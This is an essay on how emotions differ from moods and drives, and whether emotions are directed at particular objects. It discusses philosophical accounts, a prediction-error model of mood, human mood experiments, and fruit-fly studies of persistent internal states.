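Some philosophers argue that moods do have objects. Mendelovici attributes versions of this view to Peter Goldie, William Seager and Tye. On one version, elation represents the whole world as good, and an anxious mood represents the world, or something unspecified in it, as frightening. If this is right, having an object doesn't separate emotions from moods, and the criterion must require a particular object. Even then, the boundary would be a matter of degree. People can fear a dog, a dark alley, the state of the economy, or everything, and it isn't obvious when the object stops being particular.

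Mendelovici accepts that some moods are like this but thinks others are not. She argues that simply feeling elated is different from the feeling a person expresses by saying "Everything's great!" She also objects that the view requires too much of a creature, which would have to represent the whole world, or at least an unspecified something, to be anxious. This second objection matters more for animals, because it would be strange if a fly needed a more sophisticated mind to be in a mood than to fear a shadow.

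Moods might instead be about the body. In earlier work, Tye proposed that they represent departures from the body's normal equilibrium. Mendelovici replies that people don't notice many of the relevant changes, such as the release of the hormone cortisol, and that a racing heart and shortness of breath don't amount to feeling anxious. In Cochrane's subtler account, the bodily feelings left over from a bad day represent what the body is ready to do, such as fight or flee. These accounts give a mood an object, but that object is the creature itself. Requiring an object outside the creature could exclude moods, but it would also exclude embarrassment about oneself, which is plainly an emotion.

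Ortony holds the simplest view, that moods have no objects, which also makes the criterion easiest to apply. The philosopher Amy Kind supports something close to this view with the example of a father who is happy after the birth of his daughter. As he rocks her to sleep, his happiness deepens, but he doesn't come to see her, or anything else, as more wonderful than before, so the change seems to be only in how he feels.

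Mendelovici's own account lies between these views. She thinks that fear of a dog represents the dog as having a special property, scariness, much as a reader highlights an important line in a document. The dog need not really have this property, as long as representing it that way helps the person react appropriately. In an undirected mood, the person represents scariness without attaching it to anything. Kind's objection is that this seems to mean only that there is something scary around, in which case the mood has an unspecified object. Mendelovici answers that people can think of *cat* without thinking that anything is a cat, and can represent scariness in the same way.

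On this account, an emotion and its matching mood share a component, and the emotion also ties that component to an object. This explains why the two feel alike. It would also explain why the four emotion primitives don't distinguish them, since the shared component could have all four whether or not it was tied to an object. Mendelovici illustrates the tie with a person who sees a dog and a raccoon. He fears the dog in one case and the raccoon in the other, but what he sees, how afraid he is and how his body reacts are the same in both. She thinks the two experiences would still differ. A heart monitor could not detect that difference, but watching which animal he backed away from might reveal it.

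However, her theory is about conscious feelings. She says that unconscious emotions represent only in a derivative sense, or not at all. Applying her account to a fly would mean keeping the idea of a component that may or may not be tied to an object, but dropping the claim about how that component feels.

### Mood as a running average of surprises

A computational theory describes such a component without mentioning feelings. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood tracks whether things have recently been going better or worse than expected. They start from reinforcement learning, in which an animal learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each place or action. An animal that feeds on fruit can keep a separate expectation for each tree and correct it after every visit:

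new expectation for this tree = old expectation + learning rate × (fruit found − old expectation)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, or surprise. This rule is slow when the trees change together. If rain has made every tree more fruitful, the animal has to discover the fact again at each one. Eldar and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, mood, which is a running average of the surprises from all the trees:

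new mood = old mood + mood's learning rate × (surprise − old mood)

Mood then acts as a bonus on whatever the animal finds next, so that fruit seems better than it is when the animal is in a good mood:

new expectation for this tree = old expectation + learning rate × (surprise + scaling factor × mood)

In a simple example, both learning rates are one half, the scaling factor is 1, and mood starts at zero. The animal expects 10 fruits on each of three trees and finds 14 on each, so the surprise is 4 fruits per tree.

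| Tree | Mood on arrival | New expectation | New expectation without mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 13.5 | 12 |

The trees are identical, but the animal learns more from the third than from the first because its mood has improved by then. After the third tree, its mood is 3.5. If it returns to the first tree, it expects 12, finds 14 and raises its expectation to 14.75, which is more than the tree produces, so the next visit will disappoint it. Eldar and colleagues think such cycles could contribute to the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

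The animal has a separate expectation for each tree but a single mood that isn't tied to any of them. One tree that gave 7 more fruits than expected would also have raised the mood from zero to 3.5, so the mood alone doesn't show whether one tree greatly exceeded expectations or three did so by less. *Navigating Uncertainty*, which uses a version of the same rule, describes mood as a history of prediction errors "independent of state or context". The animal still expects 10 fruits from a fourth tree, which it has not visited, so its good mood is not a belief that all the trees are full.

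There is evidence for both parts of the theory. In one experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people chose between guaranteed sums of money and gambles, and rated their happiness every few trials. Their happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had won in total. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* likewise found that surprise at a gamble's outcome affected happiness more than the gamble's expected value did.

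Eldar and Niv tested whether mood changes how large rewards seem. People played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid out about as often as the first. Among people who had described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who won on the wheel later preferred the second set, and those who lost preferred the first.

The details of the rule are less certain. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues) found that early events affected reported mood more strongly, whereas a running average gives the most weight to recent ones. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rival model in which mood tracks the average reward available, minus the cost of getting it, rather than surprise. Carrillo,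 Benhamou and colleagues also simulated people's mood ratings and tried to recover the settings that had produced them. With realistic noise, their estimates of mood's effect on perceived outcomes were poor, correlating below 0.40 with the true values. Mood ratings are therefore weak evidence about how large the bonus is, and experiments on choice, such as the one with the wheel, are more informative.

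The model could support more than one account of what moods are about. Eldar and colleagues say that mood represents the overall trend of rewards, and that it can be mistaken, as when it reflects a trend that isn't there. This fits the view that moods are about the world as a whole, such as Seager's description of moods as reflecting the average value of things. The model also weakens the objection that this view requires too much of a creature, because an animal can keep a running average without thinking about the whole world. *How mood tunes prediction* describes a related proposal for anxiety, in which an anxious person expects, with low confidence, that the environment will be volatile. But the model fits Mendelovici's account equally well, since the bonus isn't tied to any particular tree and attaches to whichever one comes next. On either reading, mood has no particular object, as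 the criterion requires.

### Why hunger is harder to place

It is hard to say why hunger would not be an emotion. It varies in strength, feels unpleasant and affects many kinds of behaviour. Adolphs and Andler point out that hunger and pain are valenced and motivate behaviour, as emotions do, and see no principled way to distinguish these states from emotions by how they feel. Ortony's five conditions don't settle the matter either. Hunger meets three of them, because it is valenced and conscious and people can't turn it off at will. Whether it meets the other two, having an object and caring about it, depends on whether hunger is about anything.

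The Transmitter reports a common reason for excluding hunger and tiredness from the emotions, which concerns what triggers a state rather than its object. On this view, events inside the body trigger hunger and tiredness, whereas external events, whether real, remembered or imagined, trigger emotions. There are exceptions, since the smell of bread can make someone hungry and a dose of cholecystokinin, which acts from inside the body, can make someone panic. Pain is an edge case because an external event such as a pinprick can trigger it. Ortony mentions that the International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience", which puts it partly among the emotions.

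Hunger seems to have food as its object, because a hungry animal looks for food and stops when it has eaten enough. But food is a kind of thing, and a person can be hungry without wanting any particular meal. If that means hunger has no object, then a fear of dogs may also have none when the person has no particular dog in mind.

Alternatively, hunger may be about the body's lack of energy, which would give it a definite object, the state of one's own body. Adolphs excludes hunger because it isn't about a stimulus in the environment, but a man who fears that his heart is failing is also concerned with his own body, and his fear is an emotion.

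A third possibility is that hunger is not about anything and only strengthens many separate desires. A hungry woman wants bread, soup and apples more than she would after lunch. Each desire has an object, but the hunger that strengthens them need not have one. A diner who is too full for another potato but still wants pudding gives this idea some support, because his desires for the two foods have not faded together. On this view, hunger works much like irritability, which makes a man angry with whoever annoys him next. Hunger differs in mainly affecting responses to one kind of thing, food, but an anxious mood may be equally selective if it mainly affects responses to things that seem dangerous.

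Drives are harder than moods to separate from emotions. On most accounts, a mood has no *particular* object, though the accounts differ on whether it has some other sort. There is less agreement about hunger, because accounts differ on whether it has a definite object at all, and an animal's search for food is compatible with all of them. If hunger is about the body's lack of energy, the object criterion groups it with emotions, and if it only strengthens other desires, the criterion groups it with moods. Either way, drives don't get a category of their own.

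Appraisal separates emotions from drives better than having an object does. A locked window between a man and a savage dog can remove his fear, but hunger responds much less to such changes in the situation. A man fasting for his health will still be hungry even if he regards his hunger as a good sign, knows exactly when he will eat next, and has a full refrigerator within reach. If he had no food and no way to get any, he might be afraid of starving, but that would be a fear with its own appraisal, not a stronger hunger.

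Whether appraisal separates emotions from drives depends on what counts as appraisal. If registering something as bad for the creature is enough, then hunger involves appraisal, because it registers a shortage of energy. To exclude hunger, appraisal must also be sensitive to variables such as expectancy, agency or control. Researchers don't agree on how much is necessary. The Transmitter discusses an unpleasant puff of air to the eye, which affects several kinds of behaviour even after the puff ends. Some researchers call the resulting state an emotion, while others call it only an "affective state" because they reserve "emotion" for responses that involve interpreting the situation in context. But they haven't said clearly what counts as context. For example, the drug ketamine abolishes the unpleasant reaction to the puff, and it is unclear whether that makes the reaction dependent on context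 in their sense.

Appraisal is much less useful for separating emotions from moods. In the model of the fruit trees, every change of mood begins when the animal compares what it found with what it expected and registers whether the difference was good or bad. These are simple versions of two appraisal variables, expectancy and goal congruence. Some moods may need no appraisal, since Eldar and colleagues list sunshine among the things that affect mood. But many moods, including the one that follows Cochrane's bad day, come from events that the person appraised. Emotions therefore differ from moods mainly in having a particular object, and from drives mainly in involving a fairly rich kind of appraisal.

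In the table below, an asterisk marks a disputed answer. Whether hunger persists is disputed because it may last only as long as the body needs food. The entries for emotion are disputed because some philosophers deny that emotions have objects, and because many appraisal theorists accept that direct brain stimulation can produce components of an emotion without an appraisal.

| State | Meets the four primitives | Has a particular object | Requires appraisal |
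|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| Mood | Yes | No* | No* |
| Drive (hunger) | Yes, except perhaps persistence* | Unclear* | No, unless registering a need is enough* |

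## Do human emotions single out their objects?

In *Emotions without objects*, the philosopher Daniel Shargel (2014) argues that fear, anger and happiness are no more directed at particular things than moods are, and that experiments in social psychology support this view. If emotions differ from moods mainly in having a particular object, someone who is angry at a colleague should behave differently from someone who is irritable. Shargel doubts that anger itself makes this difference. He acknowledges that few philosophers or psychologists share his view.

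### Shargel's criterion

Shargel compares emotions to beliefs and desires. Knowing that Fred desires something doesn't help predict what he will do without knowing what he desires. If emotions have objects, predicting what an angry person will do should likewise depend on knowing whom the anger is about. So Shargel proposes that a state has a particular object only if it affects thought and behaviour in ways specific to that object. If it equally affects responses to all objects, or to all objects of one type, it has no particular object.

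For a state to be about an object, the object must do more than cause it. When Sam sees a pen on her desk and comes to believe that it is there, her belief is about the pen because the belief will play a special role in what she thinks and does about pens. If it affected her dealings with pens and pencils in exactly the same way, there would be no reason to call it a belief about a pen rather than about something to write with. Shargel adds in an earlier abstract, also called *Emotions Without Objects*, that the object need not exist. So the man who hears a false rumour about a savage dog could meet the criterion, for instance by avoiding only the park where he thinks the dog is.

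Shargel contrasts what he calls the Token Object Theory with the Type Influence Theory. On the Token Object Theory, emotions have target-specific effects, which change responses to one object more than to comparable objects. On the Type Influence Theory, they have only type-wide effects, which extend to every object of a kind. Suppose a man sees two equally fierce-looking dogs in a park and one snarls at him. On the first theory, his fear makes him warier of that dog than of the other, while on the second it makes him warier of both dogs, and of anything else that seems dangerous, to the same degree.

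Shargel defends the second theory only for basic emotions such as happiness, anger and fear, and leaves open whether it also holds for shame and guilt. He also leaves open whether fear has danger in general as its formal object, so even a fear with only type-wide effects could have one.

Shargel argues that if natural selection produced the capacity to have states about things, that capacity should affect behaviour. He is replying to the possible objection that what an emotion is about depends on how it feels, or on what would justify it, and not on behaviour. He accepts that an emotion's target-specific effects could sometimes be limited to other mental states, but he expects them to show up in behaviour at least some of the time. This seems reasonable, and it makes his criterion usable with creatures that can't describe how they feel.

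### Moods that affect unrelated judgements

The experiments Shargel relies on grew out of a theory called mood as information. According to this theory, people often judge something by implicitly asking themselves how they feel about it, and they can then mistake a mood from another source for a reaction to the thing they are judging. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in two experiments, published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*.

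In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their own lives in detail, and then rated how satisfied they were with life. The experimenters told some of them that the room had made earlier students feel tense and depressed, told others that it had made students feel elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. As Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information*, the story about the room affected the sad students' ratings but not the happy students'. Sad students' mood affected their ratings less if they could blame the room for it, and more if they had been told the room made people feel elated.

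In the second experiment, 84 students told telephone interviewers on sunny or rainy days how satisfied they were with their lives. They reported being less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the difference between sunny and rainy days at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. He points out that this is slightly more than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in that year.

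Much larger studies have not found this effect. An analysis of about 90,000 responses to an Australian household survey found almost no relation between the weather and life satisfaction. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no relation among a million Americans, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. In one survey described on the blog Overcoming Bias, people were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days, but rain made no difference. Schwarz replied to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about misattributing a mood, and that the later studies didn't measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could still be true. But if the weather barely changes how satisfied people are, the second experiment is poor evidence for the theory.

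Other evidence also suggests that moods generally have modest effects on people's answers. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, experimenters put people into good and bad moods, with little or no effect on most of their answers about work, health and personality. Replication Index, in *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, adds that people's scores on longer life-satisfaction questionnaires are very similar a month apart, which would be surprising if the scores depended heavily on passing moods.

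Even a large effect of mood would not show that emotions lack objects. Schwarz and Clore think emotions behave differently from moods, because the appraisal that produces anger also identifies its source. People are angry *about* something, so they are less likely to mistake their anger for a reaction to something else. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into an irritable mood that is no longer linked to a particular source. If so, anger has target-specific effects and irritability has type-wide ones, as the object criterion implies. Shargel needs an experiment on emotions, rather than moods, to challenge this.

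### Anger, sadness and over-correction

*Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reports four studies of how feelings affect estimates of likelihood. Shargel uses the fourth. Participants described events that had made them very angry, sad or happy, then filled in a questionnaire that checked whether the emotion had returned. Next, they estimated how common unrelated events were. They estimated, for example, how many of 20,000 people driving on American highways that day would have another driver cut sharply in front of them, or how many of Ohio State's 50,000 students would lose a friend or relative within a year.

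The researchers also used the need for cognition scale, a personality measure of how willing people are to make a mental effort. Among people who disliked mental effort, sadness raised estimates of losses, anger raised estimates of offences, and happiness raised estimates of benefits. Among people who liked mental effort, the pattern generally reversed, so that anger lowered estimates of offences. Shargel's argument depends on the direction of these effects, and he doesn't report their size.

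The reversal matters because the two main explanations of how people avoid bias make different predictions about it. On the mood-as-information account, people who see that a feeling is irrelevant leave it out of their judgement. DeSteno and colleagues propose instead that the emotion affects the judgement automatically, and that people who notice the effect then try to correct for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm person would estimate that 1,000 drivers get cut off, and that anger automatically adds 200. Someone who makes no correction answers 1,200. A more careful person realises that the anger comes from an old quarrel and tries to correct for it, but can't tell how much it added, so subtracts 300 and answers 900. If that person had simply left the anger out of the estimate, the answer would have been 1,000, or slightly more if some of the anger had still affected it, but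 not less.

Over-correction therefore suggests that the anger had already affected the estimate, even though participants had every reason to know that it had nothing to do with drivers. Shargel concludes that anger itself makes offences seem more likely, whoever commits them. A separate, effortful correction process then removes some of these effects and leaves others, so the anger appears to have been about one person from the start.

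The reversal could also be a contrast effect, in which something seems better or worse by comparison with what came before. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on how moods and emotions affect judgements, describes an apparent example, an experiment in which people found funny film clips better after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. Similarly, someone who has just relived a serious betrayal might regard fewer instances of bad driving as sharp offences and so give a lower estimate. But contrast alone doesn't explain why the reversal occurred only in people who liked mental effort, whereas correction does.

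The recalled events could also have affected the estimates directly. Writing about an insult may make other offences easier to think of, even for someone who is no longer angry. Schwarz and Clore's experiment in the soundproofed room is some evidence against this, because recalling a sad event had little effect on people who blamed their sadness on the room. But the study was small and measured satisfaction with life rather than estimates of likelihood.

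More seriously, the study did not compare an emotion's target with anything else. Participants estimated how often strangers would experience offences, losses and benefits. To apply Shargel's criterion, the researchers would also have had to ask about the person who had angered the participant, such as how likely that person was to be rude again, and ask the same about someone comparable. Anger might have raised the first estimate far more than the second. The study is therefore evidence that emotions have type-wide effects, but not that they lack target-specific ones.

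### Could a mood be responsible?

Shargel considers the objection that emotions have both target-specific and type-wide effects, and that the type-wide ones are only side effects. In another version, anger at a particular person comes with an irritable mood, and the mood rather than the anger changes the estimates. He treats these as the same objection because both suppose that separate processes produce the two kinds of effect.

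The study's design makes the second version plausible. Participants described the event and filled in a questionnaire before they made their estimates, so some may no longer have been angry at anyone in particular. A rating of how angry they felt would not show whether their anger still had a target, since an irritable person might give the same rating as someone furious with a former friend.

Shargel answers that his theory is simpler. He needs only an emotion with type-wide effects and a process of correction, whereas his opponents need both and a third process with target-specific effects. If two processes can explain everything, there is no reason to suppose a third. He therefore has to explain why people's emotions so often seem to have targets.

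In one of Shargel's examples, a man called David notices a huge hairy spider while typing at his desk and runs away. His fear makes him more sensitive to anything dangerous, but the spider is the only dangerous-looking thing in the room, so his fear seems to be about the spider in particular. He runs away from the spider, rather than in some other direction, because of his desire to avoid harm and his beliefs about how to do so. Fear only strengthens that desire, much as Shargel thinks hunger strengthens desires for particular foods.

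In another example, Susan argues with Janet and then meets Sue, who makes a mildly obnoxious remark. Her anger makes the remark seem worse than it is. But people disapprove of those who take out their anger on people who didn't cause it, so Susan has a reason to remember that Janet caused hers and to hold back with Sue. An observer then sees her being hostile only to Janet. Shargel points out that people apply much the same rule to bad moods, which shows that the rule doesn't depend on the feeling having an object.

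Shargel also answers Kenny's point that a rumour can cause a fear that is about a dog. He says that people take an emotion to have the same object as the thought that triggered it, and the rumour made the man imagine a dog. Kenny objected that people would then need evidence to work out what they were afraid of, when often they just know. Shargel replies that they do work it out, and sometimes get it wrong. Ellis's example of the wartime leader gives this reply some support, since it is hard to say whether the leader is angry with his secretary or his generals.

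Deonna and Scherer's argument that emotions need objects to be useful doesn't trouble Shargel much either. He points out that the bodily changes in anger prepare a person to attack anyone, and warn everyone nearby that an attack may come. Anger could therefore be useful by encouraging aggression in general while the body is in that condition. This explains well why anger might have type-wide effects, but it is a weaker reason to think anger has no other effects, because aggression against the wrong person can be harmful.

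These explanations show that much apparently directed behaviour is compatible with Shargel's theory. But a simpler theory is preferable only if it explains the evidence as well as its rival, and no participant in DeSteno's fourth study had to respond both to the target of an emotion and to something comparable. Shargel admits that he has not proved that target-specific effects don't exist. His more modest aim is to persuade philosophers that they need to argue that emotions have objects instead of assuming it, and he succeeds.

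Shargel's appeal to simplicity also depends on where an emotion ends and other processes begin. To hold back with Sue, Susan must keep track of where her anger came from, namely Janet. Shargel counts this link to Janet as part of the correction. Someone else could count it as part of the anger and say that it makes Susan angry at Janet and not just angry. The same question arose about the mouse and the hawk. We can't tell which description is better by counting processes, since both include the link to Janet.

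### The conflict with generalization

Anderson and Adolphs list carry-over between contexts as evidence that a state is an emotion, but by Shargel's criterion it can be evidence that the state has no particular object, and so make it look more like a mood to a philosopher. The more evenly the shaken honeybees' pessimism extends to everything they meet, the less reason there is to think it is about the shaking or anything else in particular.

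The conflict doesn't affect the other two parts of generalization, which are the range of causes and effects. Dogs, cliffs and spiders can all cause fear, but each episode of fear could still be about only one of them. Fear of a dog can change a man's heart rate, hormones and posture at once without making him more wary of other dogs.

Carry-over doesn't rule out an object either. The widow's grief may be wide-ranging and still affect her most when she sees her husband's coat. The evidence counts against an object when the state changes responses to its supposed target no more than responses to comparable things. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure responses to the target as well as to other things.

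### How to measure a target-specific effect

The measurement takes two steps. Researchers first find how much the state changes the response to each object:

effect on an object = response to it in the state − response to it in a neutral state

They then compare the target with matched objects, which are as similar to it as possible in everything else that affects the response:

target-specific effect = effect on the target − mean effect on the matched objects

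Suppose a dog lunges at a man in the park, and researchers then measure how far he stays from that dog and from three others of the same size and breed.

| | Distance from the dog that lunged | Mean distance from three similar dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, before the lunge | 3 m | 3 m |
| Afraid, just after the lunge | 9 m | 5 m |
| Calm, a week later | 7 m | 3 m |

After the lunge, the frightened man stays 6 metres further from the dog that lunged than he did before, and 2 metres further from the other dogs. The target-specific effect seems to be 6 − 2 = 4 metres. If he had also stayed 6 metres further from the other dogs, this effect would have been zero, however frightened he was.

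But the lunge also taught him that this dog is dangerous, and he might act on that lesson long after his fear has gone. In the table, he is calm a week later but still stays 7 metres away from the dog. If the researchers use that week as the neutral state, fear adds 9 − 7 = 2 metres for the dog that lunged and 5 − 3 = 2 metres for the others, so the target-specific effect is zero. The apparent effect of 4 metres came entirely from what he had learned. If he had instead stayed 4 metres away from the dog that week, fear would have added 5 metres for that dog and 2 for the others, leaving a target-specific effect of 3 metres that a lasting association could not explain.

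The difference between the target and the matched objects must therefore vary with the state, and shrink or disappear when the state fades. After a week, the man may also have started to forget the lesson, which would make the effect of fear look larger than it was. It would be better to calm him soon after the lunge and measure the distances again.

Even a difference that varies with the state can mislead, because fear might multiply a person's caution rather than add a fixed amount to it. Suppose the man, when calm, now stays 7 metres from the dog that lunged and 3 metres from the others, and any fright doubles both distances, to 14 and 6 metres. Fear then adds 7 metres for one dog and 3 for the others, which gives a target-specific effect of 4 metres even though fear doubles every distance. Shargel's explanation of David and the spider could work this way, since it says fear strengthens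 a desire to avoid whatever already seems dangerous.

One way to rule this out is to choose a matched dog that has also lunged at the man before and that he also keeps 7 metres from when calm. Another is to frighten him equally with something unrelated, such as a near miss with a car. If the near miss also makes him stay an extra 4 metres from the dog that lunged, compared with the other dogs, the difference is not evidence that his original fear was about that dog.

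A further problem with testing people is that they can correct their own reactions. The man might tell himself that the other dogs have done nothing wrong and make himself walk past them. Researchers could make such corrections harder by having him count backwards in sevens as he walks. Shargel's theory implies that he should then become about as wary of the other dogs as of the one that lunged, provided they all seem equally dangerous to him when he is calm. If he stayed warier of the one that lunged, correction would be a poor explanation for the difference, and there would be good reason to think his fear was about that dog.

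## Can a fly's state be directed at something?

Fruit flies are easier to test than people in some ways. Experimenters can control almost everything a fly experiences and use light to activate selected groups of its neurons. Flies are also unlikely to have a sense of fairness that would stop them from taking out anger on a bystander. But most researchers have focused on whether flies have lasting internal states at all, so few have tested whether a fly in such a state responds differently to its target than to something similar.

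### Flies under a shadow

The year after Anderson and Adolphs published their list of primitives, Anderson's laboratory applied it to flies. In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) repeatedly passed a dark paddle over flies in an enclosed arena to imitate a predator. The flies ran faster, hopped and occasionally froze. They ran and hopped more when the paddle's shadow passed more times or at shorter intervals, and they stayed agitated after the last pass.

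The researchers also tested hungry flies that had gathered on food. According to Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, the shadow drove them off the food for several seconds, during which they ran around the arena. The flies took longer to return after more shadows.

Gibson and colleagues could reproduce these results with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and drains away in between. In its simplest form:

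state after a shadow = fraction of the state left since the last shadow + 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each shadow adds 1 to the fly's state and that half of the state decays before the next shadow. Three shadows then bring it to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If the shadows come faster, so that only a quarter decays between them, the state reaches 1, 1.75 and 2.31. The fly goes back to its food once the state has fallen far enough, which takes longer from a higher peak.

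The graded running and hopping are good evidence of scalability, and the delay before the flies returned is good evidence of persistence. Leaving the food is weaker evidence of negative valence and of generalization to another context, though Gibson and colleagues thought it suggested both. The shadow appeared while the flies were feeding, so they weren't carrying a state into an unrelated situation, whereas the shaken honeybees were. A fly that starts running will also leave its food whether or not it finds the shadow unpleasant.

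None of these measures shows what the state is about. A fly that runs around a closed arena isn't running away from anything in particular. It might run just as fast whether it was afraid of the paddle, the food patch where the shadow appeared, or nothing at all. The leaky integrator has the same limitation as the mood of the animal in the fruit trees, because a single number can represent how much threat there has been lately but not what the threat was.

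The experiment would be more informative with two identical food patches, only one of which ever came under the shadow. Flies that avoided the shaded patch for longer than the other would at least be treating two similar things differently, though they might simply have learned that one was dangerous. Testing flies singly would also help. Kajtor, Billes and colleagues (2025) did this in *Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson’s disease*, using 40 passing shadows at unpredictable intervals.

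### Jumping at sticks

Anderson compared the flies to himself on a hike. He told WPSU that if he met a rattlesnake, he would probably jump at every snakelike object for minutes afterwards, even a stick. This is a type-wide effect. His fear might still be about the snake, but jumping at sticks would not be evidence of that. A more informative test would be whether he kept further away from the bush the snake had disappeared into than from other bushes.

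The air puffs that keep flies active for about ten minutes also make them overreact to other startling stimuli, according to the review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* cites evidence from several species that threatened animals become more averse to things they see. For example, a sound that startles a fish also makes it startle more at a looming object.

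Another example is the shaken-honeybee experiment that Bateson and colleagues published in 2011, which used a judgement-bias test. In such tests, an animal typically learns that one cue leads to something good and another to something bad, and the experimenters then see how it responds to a cue in between. Anderson and Adolphs cite the bees' pessimism about an ambiguous odour as evidence that a state can spread, but it doesn't show that the state was about anything. Experimenters could test for an object by presenting one odour during the shaking and seeing whether the bees became more pessimistic about it than about an equally ambiguous one. They would then have to rule out that the bees had merely learned to associate that odour with being shaken.

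### A state switched on with light

In *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues (2015) produced a lasting state without any threat or rival. They searched more than 3,000 genetic lines of flies for neurons that make males fight when artificially activated. They found about 20 such lines, and in three of them the males also courted more. These three lines had P1 neurons in common, a small male-only cluster that researchers had thought controlled only courtship.

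After one minute of light on these neurons, pairs of males lunged at each other for at least ten minutes. Two fighting males might keep provoking each other, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an opaque barrier between the males. They activated the neurons for a minute, waited ten minutes and removed the barrier. For at least the last five minutes of the wait, the males had stopped singing and were moving no more than usual. Yet when they met, they lunged more than males that had received no light.

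The state therefore began and lasted for ten minutes with no opponent in sight. The males aimed their lunges at another fly, but that fly had not caused the state. They were like Cochrane's irritable man on his way home, who will lose his temper with whoever provokes him next.

Hoopfer and colleagues consider two explanations. On the direct model, P1 neurons start separate lasting states for aggression and for courtship. On the indirect model, they start a single neutral state, and the male fights or courts depending on the sex of the next fly he meets. Attacks never began in step with the light, which supports the indirect model, but the researchers also had preliminary evidence for the direct model, that P1 neurons activate other neurons specific to aggression. Neither model gives the state a particular object, because even a state specific to aggression need not be aggression towards anyone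 in particular.

The males lunged less at opponents that lacked pheromone-producing cells. But neither kind of opponent had caused the state, so this difference shows which flies provoke an attack rather than which fly the state is about.

Even brief contact with a female activates P1 neurons, and males fight only when there is something to fight over, such as food or a mate. Hoopfer and colleagues therefore speculate that the state might serve as a memory of a mating partner and make the male attack a rival he meets later. If so, a theory like Prinz's would imply that the light made males represent a female who was never there. But the state would have a particular object only if it concerned one female. If it only indicated that females were around, it would be closer to the good mood of an animal that has recently found plenty of fruit. Researchers could test this by checking whether a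 male in this state treats the female he met differently from a similar female.

P1 neurons don't stay active for long after the light goes off, so something else must sustain the state. According to *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, Jung and colleagues (2020) traced lasting courtship and aggression in males to continuous activity in a different group, pCd neurons. Females have comparable states. *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females* found that activating pC1 neurons changed females' receptivity to males, response to male song and aggression for minutes afterwards, and compared these effects to those of emotion states. In 2025, *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* reported that stimulating aIPg neurons for 30 seconds left females aggressive for at least ten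 minutes, although those neurons did not stay active either.

### Steering by whatever is in view

If the state has no target of its own, something else must direct the fly's behaviour, and vision seems to do this in courtship. In 2021, Sten and colleagues found that P1 neurons directly or indirectly increase the gain of LC10a neurons, which help a male track a female. Gain is how strongly a neuron responds to a given signal.

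*Social state gates vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila* describes that result and adds a possible mechanism. The experimenters tethered males and showed them a moving dot, which the males sometimes began to court as if it were a female. Two kinds of neuron, both called TuTuA, did not respond to the dot while the males only looked at it. When a male started courting, one kind became more active and the other less active, which could free the LC10a neurons from inhibition.

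An undirected state could therefore produce accurately aimed behaviour. The state would strengthen the male's response to anything that moved like a female, and he would use vision to locate whichever such object was in front of him. If the experimenters replaced the dot with an identical one, he should follow the new dot just as keenly. The mouse's flight from the hawk might work the same way.

Two recent findings fit this account. *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements* (2026) suggests that a courting male uses visual landmarks on the female's body to position himself, so even his finer steering depends on what he can see. *Ecological cues orchestrate concerted courtship in a Drosophila host specialist* (2025) found that the surroundings affect whether courtship lasts in *Drosophila erecta*, a relative of the usual laboratory fly. Activating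 P1 neurons in these males produced only brief courtship of an immobilised female, but the males kept courting when the experimenters added the smell of vinegar.

Counting the visual tracking as part of the state would make the state about the dot, but only while the male could see it. The woman on the dark street can still be afraid of the man after she has turned a corner and lost sight of him. To show that a fly's state has an object in this sense, researchers would need to find that it affects the fly's behavior toward one target more than toward another after both have been out of view.

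### Losing to a particular opponent

The best evidence of this kind comes from fights. In *Learning and memory associated with aggression in Drosophila melanogaster* (2006), Yurkovic and colleagues paired male flies, which fought for up to five hours. As one male came to dominate, he lunged more and the other retreated more. The researchers separated the males for 30 minutes, then paired each with either the same opponent or an unfamiliar one. Familiar pairs had fewer encounters in the first ten minutes, and losers fought differently against the winner they knew than against other winners. The review *Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies* reports that in second fights losers were less likely to lunge at any opponent, and highly unlikely to lunge at a familiar one.

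Defeat changed how males behaved towards other flies in general and towards the winner in particular. The general effect was strong: losers won none of their second fights, whether against familiar winners, unfamiliar winners or flies that had never fought. A male that gives up against everyone may have learned that fighting doesn't work, which has more to do with control than with having an object. But losers were especially reluctant to attack the fly that had beaten them, as we would expect if they feared that fly in particular.

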